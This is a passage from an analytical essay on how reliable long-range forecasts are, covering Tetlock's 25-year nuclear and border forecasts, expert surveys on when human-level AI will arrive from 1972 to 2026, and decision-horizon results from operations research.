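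Steady trends can mislead people too. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years human life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Life expectancy in the United States rose by less than two years over that decade.

### Why old predictions are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser hoped to learn from such records whether his employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, should rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He searched for systematic studies, commissioned a new one from the team that produced Fye's study, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

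Long-range forecasts are often hard to check because their wording is vague. A forecaster in 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another forecaster that year expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might qualify, or a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else. Muehlhauser contrasts these with a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check (it was about 370). But even a precise forecast can be hard to check if governments stop collecting the figures. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, his researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which started at age 15.

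Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if she gave each one a 50% chance, but badly if she gave each one 90%. Readers can't infer a probability from words such as "likely", because people use them for very different probabilities.

In 1964 Isaac Asimov described the world of 2014, and in 2014 the press praised him for his accuracy. His is one of the few well-known forecasts that reach beyond a working lifetime, but Kott and Perconti knew of no numerical assessment of it. The consultancy Arb Research has since graded predictions by Asimov and two other science-fiction writers, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, for Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, who concluded in 2022 that the track record of futurists seemed "fine". Whether it was fine depends on how hard their predictions were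 to make at the time. There is no baseline for that, and it is very difficult to judge fairly once one knows what happened.

These gaps prevent enthusiasts from proving that long-range forecasters have skill and sceptics from proving that they do no better than a baseline, since both claims require a baseline for comparison. To test for skill properly, somebody would have had to ask precise questions decades ago, record probabilities, and wait.

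### Forecasts of bombs and borders over 25 years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested forecasts over decades almost by accident. His long study of political experts in the 1980s and 1990s was mainly about the next five years, and people often cite it to show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock once wrote that nobody could predict politics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But he had also asked small groups a few questions about the next 25 years, in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

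The questions covered subjects that change slowly but do change. One set asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years and prove it with at least one test explosion. Thirteen people answered in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons, and 34 answered in 1997, including eleven specialists. The other set, used only in 1997, asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes, and nine of the 34 people were specialists in those. The non-specialists on each topic were well-educated generalists. Everyone answered anonymously, at about one country a minute, on a scale in steps of ten percentage points.

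The base-rate forecast in the table had an unfair advantage because it used the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known at the start. The skill figures are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share of events that happened | Brier score: base rate | Generalists | Specialists | Specialists' skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
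| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had about half the error of the base-rate forecast. The generalists also beat it, but by a smaller margin. On borders, the specialists were no better than the generalists. Both groups still beat the base rate after 25 years, but they had lost most of the skill they showed at ten years.

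The specialists did well without predicting nuclear weapons everywhere. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, lists the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India between 71% and 75%, while generalists gave them little more than even odds. For Taiwan, the specialists said 1% and the generalists 7%. The specialists' worst miss was Iran, which had not tested a weapon by 2022. They gave it 52%, and the generalists gave it 46%.

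This evidence is limited, because every nuclear event in the data comes from three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. The statistical tests compare scores on 126 combinations of country, starting year and period, but these are far from independent, since Pakistan alone supplies six of them. If North Korea's government had collapsed in the famine of the 1990s, the specialists would look considerably less accurate. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and rushed answers, and say they made success more likely by asking easy questions about a placid period.

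The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb after 2008, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, everyone's scores became much worse, but most of the advantage remained. The advantage also remained when they considered only the hard cases, so it doesn't depend on the specialists knowing that countries like Sweden would not acquire nuclear weapons. This is still one result, on one subject that the researchers chose partly because it seemed predictable.

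### Why specialists did better on bombs

Daniel Treisman was one of three political scientists who wrote commentaries on the study. His explanation, as Tetlock and colleagues summarise it, is *causal regularity*, meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same result. Expertise helps most when a subject is regular, but not so regular that everyone can see the pattern. A government needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for too many different reasons for one person to learn them all, and few people are experts on both Sri Lanka and Quebec. Treisman adds that a distant outcome is sometimes easier to predict than a near one. For example, economic development may make a country more likely to become democratic over decades but be little help in predicting whether it will do so next year.

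Etel Solingen suspected that the generalists were applying one big theory, that states in a dangerous world will sooner or later arm themselves. The generalists did give higher probabilities than the specialists to six of the eight countries that were risks under this theory but never tested a weapon. Germany and Iran were the exceptions. The specialists seem to have paid more attention to reasons for states to hold back, such as domestic politics and sanctions.

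In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast thinks technical knowledge explains the difference. A well-informed newspaper reader can follow a border dispute but is likely to underestimate how hard it is to make a nuclear weapon. These explanations are broadly compatible, though all three came after the results were known. Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing such ideas in a new tournament from 2024 to 2049, for example by giving generalists a checklist of the specialists' questions.

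The reply also includes a measure that is easier to understand than the Brier score. It is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 50%. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists scored 97% and the generalists 89%. On borders, the figure was about 75%, down from 86% at five years. Even the border forecasts could be useful to someone who only needs to know which countries to watch.

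Poast's more basic objection is that yes-or-no questions are the wrong ones, because a good theory predicts that something will happen *if* something else does. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to violent instability. Most people count that as a failure because the major powers of western and central Europe stayed at peace. But he had assumed in a footnote that NATO would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That goes too far, because nobody finds out whether a forecast was right when its condition fails, and over forty years most interesting conditions will fail. He makes a stronger case that conditional forecasts are more useful, and Tetlock and colleagues agree. A government would rather know how much sanctions would change Iran's chances than be told that they are 30%.

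### From 25 years to forty

No study of this quality exists at forty years. The longest forecasts in Tetlock's data are from 1997, when he asked for the chance of nuclear war within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Over 25 years, specialists put it at 11% and generalists at 18%, and the specialists have the better score so far. A war before 2022 would have reversed that result. Over 50 years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 29% and 30%, and nobody can score those forecasts until 2047 unless a war happens first.

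One can extend the shorter records, with some risk. Tetlock and colleagues fitted the growth of the average Brier score *B* over *t* years with the curve

*B*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/α)^−β),

which starts at zero and rises towards 1, with α and β setting its pace and shape. For borders, they project that forecasters will do no better than someone who always says 50% soon after fifty years. For nuclear weapons, they project that specialists will still beat that person at a hundred.

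The base rate is a fairer baseline than always saying 50%, which is very weak. If we fit the same form of curve to the 25-year border score and the fifty-year crossing point, the score at forty years is about 0.21. If borders keep changing at the rate of 1997 to 2022, about a third of those on the list will have changed after forty years, and a base-rate forecast will score 0.22. Border forecasters would then have almost no skill left. The same calculation for the nuclear specialists gives about 0.07, against 0.15 for the base rate, so they would keep about half of their skill. These figures assume that the world goes on much as it did in the data, which a forty-year forecaster can't take for granted.

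Forecasters also make a known mistake when they stretch a forecast over a longer period. If the yearly chance of an event is *p* and stays the same, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 33% over forty years and 63% over a hundred. When people extend a forecast to a longer period, they tend to stay too close to their first number. In Tetlock's data, most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their estimates for 10 and 25 years by less than a constant risk implies. A five-year risk of 10% becomes 57% over forty years. Anyone using such a forecast can make this correction, provided the risk is constant. Averaging several people's forecasts is another easy way to improve accuracy, and in this study it helped most at 25 years.

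Applied to all subjects, the skill premise is probably already false at 25 years, and there is no good reason to think that all skill disappears by forty. The manager of the materials laboratory can be much more confident in the narrower claim that forecasts of when new physical technologies will arrive have a record of low hit rates and great overconfidence, and that nobody has shown forecasters can beat a baseline at any distance close to forty years. He would be right to distrust a forecast that names the year in which fusion will arrive, but he can still reasonably consider fusion in forty years more likely than human hibernation.

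### Paying forecasters who won't be there

Better evidence would require forecasters who try hard, but they have little reason to when forecasting forty years ahead. A 45-year-old expert will be 85 when her forecast comes due, and her reputation will already rest on other things. The organisers will have moved on too. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range studies he looked at had never checked the forecasts.

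A betting market doesn't easily solve this. Suppose a contract pays £1 in forty years if fusion is supplying the grid by then, and an expert who is sure the chance is 55% can buy it for 50p. She expects a gain of 10%, which is only 0.24% a year over forty years. The forty-year government bonds mentioned earlier pay 2% a year after inflation. To match that, even ignoring risk, she would have to buy the contract for less than 25p. The market price could therefore stay badly wrong for decades because correcting it wouldn't be worthwhile, unless the organisers invested the stakes and paid out the returns.

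*Reciprocal scoring* is a way to reward forecasters before the outcome is known. The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and keep them apart. Each forecaster gives a probability and predicts the other group's median answer, and the organisers reward her according to how close that prediction is. She can't talk to the other group, so her best guide to its answers is usually her own careful estimate of the truth, since its members are trying to estimate the same thing.

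In 2021, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, on questions that would soon be settled. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those scored on what actually happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, then used the method in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity up to 2100. But a test on short-range questions can't show that the method works on long-range ones, where the forecasters may all be wrong in the same way.

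In Tetlock's older data, from 1997, specialists and generalists gave forecasts of nuclear war over fifty years that were, on average, within one percentage point of each other. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded both groups well for agreeing, whether or not either knew anything. It could also have penalised specialists for what they knew. A specialist who rightly gave North Korea 72% would have scored better by predicting 52% if the other group consisted of generalists. The organisers therefore have to choose people for the second group who already know the subject well, but for forecasts forty years ahead they have very little evidence of who those people are.

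## Surveys of when human-level AI will arrive, 1972 to 2026

Researchers have been forecasting when human-level AI will arrive for longer than a working lifetime. The oldest known survey of their forecasts is from 1972, and some of the dates they predicted have already passed.

### The Serbelloni meeting

In June 1972 ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, discussing how machine intelligence might affect society. Donald Michie, who headed the machine-intelligence department at Edinburgh University, organised the meeting with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. His guests included John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". All of them worked in the field except Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a layman.

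Powell (2023) reconstructs the discussion from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. The group worried that people would lose control of systems too complex to understand, that automated city networks would disregard human values, that computers would help "political megalomaniacs", and that countries would compete ruthlessly to build them. They suggested remedies, such as state monitoring of who could use large databases. But the joint conclusion they then signed made no commitments, because they thought machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate".

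Powell argues that this was disingenuous. The group had just spent five days speculating, and Michie had given them a questionnaire about arrival dates to fill in on the first day and again on the last. She also suspects a financial motive, because the mathematician James Lighthill was about to advise the British government to move money away from Michie's kind of research. Michie's 1971 plan for the meeting covered only threats, such as unemployment and military dangers, but the write-up gave benefits about equal space. McCarthy had a different reason to wait, since he expected AI itself to help people work out which policies were best.

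Powell is right that the group did not really think it too early to speculate. But someone can list risks in good faith and still believe that nobody knows enough to act on them. Her evidence of a financial motive is mostly timing, and Michie's later behaviour counts against it. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the same questions and tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he couldn't find the money or enough willing participants. McCarthy's argument that people should wait because later decision-makers will know more is a serious one, and an early version of the action premise. It works only if they learn more in time to use it, which McCarthy could not promise. In 1977 he expected human-level AI to take "five to 500 years", according to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016).

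### Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists

Michie's article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) includes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence. When asked how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human, 27% said twenty or less, 32% said twenty to fifty and 42% said more than fifty, according to Muehlhauser. The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.

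These researchers were more cautious than the field's reputation suggests. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that machines would reach human-level intelligence in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, is famous for writing in 1960 that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. But Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment. The median answer in Michie's poll was fifty years. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) found that almost every later survey had given a shorter time.

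The people surveyed in 1972 who chose twenty years or less were clearly wrong. Most observers would say that those who chose twenty to fifty years were wrong too, though that period ended in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some researchers now think human-level AI already exists. The 42% who chose more than fifty years may still be right.

Fye and colleagues count a forecast as correct if its error is within 30% of the forecast's length. By that standard, the median fifty-year forecast from 1972 has not failed yet, since it would be correct if human-level AI arrived between 2007 and 2037. However, a correct forecast would be weak evidence of skill. Grace notes that there seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who meant 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. Michie's respondents also gave no probabilities, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, he explained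 very little about the poll's methods.

Michie wrote that an "objective basis is lacking at present" for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop or how it would affect society, so he could only record opinions and suggest what better studies might examine. This is close to the skill premise, but he didn't conclude that people should ignore the subject. In the same closing section he described the danger of cities depending on systems that people could no longer understand or control, and suggested auditing computer programs as one protection. About half of the respondents who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

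### Etzioni's survey and the meaning of "more than 25 years"

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had a survey sent to 193 fellows of the main American AI association. Its one question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, defined in a quotation from Bostrom as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results.

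| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. This is the horizon objection with a shorter limit. Under the earlier assumptions, 37.5% of people working in 2016 would still be working 25 years later.

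The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni never asked whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked, in a survey that included the hundred most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom himself thought the dates in his surveys were, if anything, too early. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, yet he was, and is, one of the best-known people warning about the risk. So people can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and also that it is probably more than 25 years away. If preparation takes that long, as Russell thinks it may, they have a reason to warn about the danger early.

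Dafoe and Russell also argue that Etzioni's results were what one would expect from the survey he was attacking. For that survey, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 for the dates by which they gave human-level machine intelligence various chances of arriving. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Someone with those views has to choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than human-level intelligence.

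They are right about the bins, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 26 years and one who expected it in 500 had to give the same answer. They go too far in saying that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, because a fellow who gave it a 60% chance of ever arriving would probably also have avoided "never". In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and wrote that the two sides still differed on many details, but he did not defend his reading of the bins.

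### What a forty-year median says about the next 25 years

Suppose one of Etzioni's fellows had a median of forty years. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the probability that superintelligence arrives within *t* years is

P(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/40).

That gives a 35% chance that it would come within 25 years. She would still have had to tick "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted her among the people who thought it beyond the foreseeable horizon.

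The median alone doesn't determine these figures, because different distributions can have the same median. The table shows four forecasters whose medians are all forty years.

| What the forecaster believes | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chance is the same every year | 16% | 29% | 35% |
| Every one of the next eighty years is equally likely | 13% | 25% | 31% |
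| Three breakthroughs must come one after another | 3% | 15% | 24% |
| AI comes soon by present methods, or much later | 26% | 41% | 43% |

The third forecaster thinks each breakthrough has the same constant yearly chance, but nobody can start on the second until the first is made. The fourth gives a 30% chance that present methods are enough, in which case AI will arrive within the next fifteen years. Otherwise he expects a long wait, with about a 0.8% chance of AI arriving each year.

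The three-breakthrough forecaster has the best case for ignoring AI for now. Yet even she gives AI about a one in four chance of arriving within 25 years, and she can watch for the first breakthrough, which would shorten her forecast considerably. The forecaster who expects AI either soon or much later has a median of forty years, but he thinks AI is unlikely to arrive around then. If the fifteen years pass without AI, he should move his median much later.

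### How the medians moved

The most useful series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 polled people who had published at leading AI conferences. The main question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone had adopted it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. A smaller group answered a different question about the *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

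*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the first three surveys. The fourth took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Its figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Years ahead | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Years ahead |
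| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey. The average forecast then was 36.6 years, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so the difference is probably one of rounding.)

In 2016, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task was just beyond a working lifetime away, and by the end of 2024 it was less than half a working lifetime away. The forecast date for every occupation has always been more than a working lifetime away. This is odd, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ so much. One possible reason is that, before answering about occupations,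 respondents had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do.

The wording of the time question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's date for an even chance of machines doing every task was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. The published figure of 24 years combines the two.

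Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations, and used the median of individual forecasts at each date where Grace and colleagues had used the average. This moved the date by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving from 2047 to 2073, fifty years after the survey. He has very little confidence that the median is the better way to combine forecasts, but his result means that an analyst's choices could move the same people's forecast from within a working lifetime to beyond it.

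The earlier part of the forecast also matters to anyone who relies on the later dates. Grace and colleagues' averages follow the constant-chance formula surprisingly closely up to the median. With a median of 93 years, as for occupations in 2023, the formula gives a 10% chance after 14 years, in 2037, which is also the year they report. It gives about a 26% chance within forty years. Beyond the median, the formula gives dates much earlier than the averages do, because some respondents expect full automation only after many centuries, if ever. Few respondents hold the average view. Adamczewski found that many put the probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100%.

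### Time passing and minds changing

Between 2016 and 2024, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Because eight years had also passed, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The forecast date moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period when ChatGPT came out.

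Even this may understate how far researchers changed their minds. If a forecaster believes that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, her median date moves back a year for each year that it does not arrive. A median of 45 years in 2016 would still be 45 years in 2024, so her date would move from 2061 to 2069. Compared with 2069, the date of 2042 is a revision of 27 years. For the same reason, an expert who says "forty years" in every decade is not necessarily being foolish, since she may believe that the chance is the same every year.

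The surveys did not follow the same people, so a change in who replied could look like a change of mind. Grace and colleagues drew their 2022 respondents from two conferences, and in 2023 they added three more and a journal. But people from the new sources had similar opinions to the others, so this probably doesn't explain a shift of thirteen years. In 2024 only about 10% of the people invited replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Portfolio reports a possible bias in the other direction. People at the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names, so they are probably under-represented, and many of them would presumably give earlier dates.

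Forecasts also moved later. The predicted date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier again. By 2023, researchers gave later dates for 15 of 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey. They also gave later dates for machines replacing surgeons, lorry drivers and shop assistants, but an earlier date for the automation of AI research. From 2022 to 2023, dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average moved by only one year.

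Forecasts for tasks moved by an average of one year and the forecast for human-level AI moved by thirteen, partly because the same proportional change moves a distant date further. If researchers decided that everything would take a third less time, a date 38 years away would move by almost thirteen years, but one five years away would move by less than two. Forecasts beyond a working lifetime are therefore the most likely to change by decades when people learn something new, and a planner given a forecast of forty years should expect it to change considerably.

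Surveying the same people more than once gives cleaner evidence of how forecasts change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level. The average rose modestly, by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

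### Where the forecasts stood in 2026

The same panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, also forecast when more than half of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

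The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100, so the overall forecast is later. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the headline date. This correction is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.

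Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey by the AI Futures Project, a group best known for a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, gave much earlier dates. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports their median as 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. They chose to take part, so they were probably people who already expected rapid progress. Their forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI test scores, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

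The table lists these medians with the share of today's workers who will still be working at each date, assuming their ages are spread evenly from 25 to 65.

| Who forecast | What would have happened | Median | Years from 2026 | Today's workers still working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers in AI Futures' survey, 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | 4 | 90% |
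| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 16 | 60% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2047 | 21 | 48% |
| Experts on the same panel | The same event, with the same condition | 2050 | 24 | 40% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | 72 | 0% |

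The definitions explain less of this range than one might expect. The institute's AGI need not do physical work, can cost five times as much as a person, and can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. This should make it easier to achieve than machines that do every task more cheaply than people, yet the experts' date for it is eight years later. Much of the difference must come from who answered and how the question was asked. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

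The panel's short-range forecasts give some reason to think its members underestimate how fast AI is progressing. They predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a model from the company Anthropic. Misjudging the next eight months doesn't show that a date of 2050 is wrong, but the short-range forecasts are the only ones anyone can check so far.

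The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already existed, where AGI meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 12.7% thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years, compared with 67.5% of Etzioni's fellows in 2016. The comparison is loose, because Etzioni's fellows were senior people with long careers and Cybernews accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

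### Whether forecasters choose convenient dates

Kelly's Maes-Garreau law holds that people place favourable changes just inside their own lifetimes. If true, it would undermine all of these dates, because they would reflect the forecasters' ages more than the prospects for AI. The best data for testing it are public predictions of human-level AI collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In these data, AI Impacts found a near-zero correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to human-level AI, which means that age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation.

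Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also found little support for the law in an earlier version of the data. Sotala used each person's first prediction and assumed a life expectancy of 80. Of 46 people, 19 expected AI within their lifetime and 27 after their death.

AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for other technologies. People who hope to upload their minds to a computer have a motive to expect the technology before they die, but human-level AI does not offer them the same escape from death. Kelly also suggested that people set their predictions before their own death because they find it hard to imagine the world after it. This explanation would apply to human-level AI as much as to uploading, and the MIRI data count against it.

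In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast fell from 45 years away to 18 in eight years, a drop too large to be explained by the researchers having fewer years left to live. Bostrom's remark that two decades is a "sweet spot" for predictions of radical change fits the latest survey better than the earlier ones. If AI researchers simply preferred dates about twenty years away, their median in 2016 would have been around 2036, but it was 2061. His suspicion will look stronger if the next few surveys all give about eighteen years, although researchers who believed that human-level AI had the same chance of arriving each year would also give those answers.

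## When a distant forecast changes what should be done now

The energy minister may accept that fusion power has an even chance of arriving within forty years, care about the people who will use it, and still rightly see no reason to change many of his decisions this year. Operations researchers have proved something similar about trading and stock-keeping. But the action premise covers every decision anyone makes today, and some of the minister's decisions depend on when fusion arrives.

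### How far ahead a planner needs to look

Sethi and Bes (1988), in *Dynamic Stochastic Optimization Problems in the Framework of Forecast and Decision Horizons*, gave the decision-relevant horizon a general mathematical form. Sethi and Chutani (2024), in *Forecast and Decision Horizons in a Commodity Trading Model*, explain it with a planner whose problem runs from time 0 to time *T*. She first has to settle what to do up to time *t*₁. If nothing after time τ affects those first decisions, with

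0 ≤ *t*₁ ≤ τ ≤ *T*,

then τ is her decision-relevant horizon. It is *strong* if her first decisions stay the same whatever happens after τ. It is *weak* if they stay the same only when later events keep within certain limits.

Suppose a grain trader has an empty warehouse that holds 100 tonnes. She trades once a week, can fill or empty the warehouse in a day, and pays £2 a week to store a tonne. Wheat costs £200 a tonne today and will cost £210 next week. She should fill the warehouse today, because she can sell the wheat next week for a profit of £8 a tonne after storage. The price the week after that doesn't affect this decision. If it is going to be £400 she will keep the wheat, and if it is going to be £50 she will sell everything next week, but she is right to buy today either way.

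Now suppose next week's price will be £195. She should buy nothing today, even if she knows that wheat will cost £400 the week after, because she can fill the warehouse more cheaply next week. With prices *p*₁ today and *p*₂ next week, and a storage cost *s*, each tonne she buys today gains her

*p*₂ − *p*₁ − *s*.

She should buy as much as she can store if this is positive and nothing if it is negative. Later prices don't appear in the formula because next week she can buy or sell at price *p*₂ to reach any level of stock, whatever she did today. She therefore has a strong horizon of one week.

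The trader in Sethi and Chutani's example starts with one unit of wheat and can buy or sell at most one unit per period. The price falls for two periods and then rises, and his best plan is to sell everything in the first period. If he has unlimited storage, his horizon is weak, because this plan is best only as long as the later price stays below a line that rises with the cost of storage. If his warehouse holds only one unit, he has a strong horizon after about 2.8 periods, meaning that no price after that point can change his first decision. By then he will have refilled the warehouse at lower prices, so there would be no room for wheat he had kept back from the first period.

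In *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* (1994), Federgruen and Tzur looked at how long such horizons usually are. They generated 435 problems in which a firm must meet changing demand, pays a fixed cost for each order, and pays to store unused stock. For each problem they computed the shortest horizon needed to settle the first order, and found these horizons "surprisingly short". The median horizon covered only two orders, counting the first, in 20 of their 25 main groups of problems, and three orders in the other five. Sethi and Chutani cite a similar result for companies that store electricity in Great Britain, where the horizon was between one and fifteen days.

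This is the best formal support for the horizon objection. A firm that only needs to look two orders ahead has no use for a forecast about 2066, however accurate. Even where later information would help a little, it may not be worth paying for. Most firms plan for a limited number of periods, carry out the first part of the plan and then plan again. *A theory of rolling horizon decision making* (1991) attributes this practice largely to the cost of forecasting.

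But two orders span two weeks for a bakery and most of a century for a country that replaces its power stations every forty years. Federgruen and Tzur's horizons also grew longer when orders were expensive and when conditions changed slowly. The median horizon was three periods when orders were cheap and conditions changed at random, and 27 when orders were expensive and conditions tended to persist. They explain that when conditions vary a lot, some period soon is likely to be such a good time to order that nothing later can affect the decision now. Most of the 200 or so papers in the bibliography *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* are about matters such as stock, production and machine replacement, where a manager can often correct a mistake at the next order.

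### Slow and irreversible decisions

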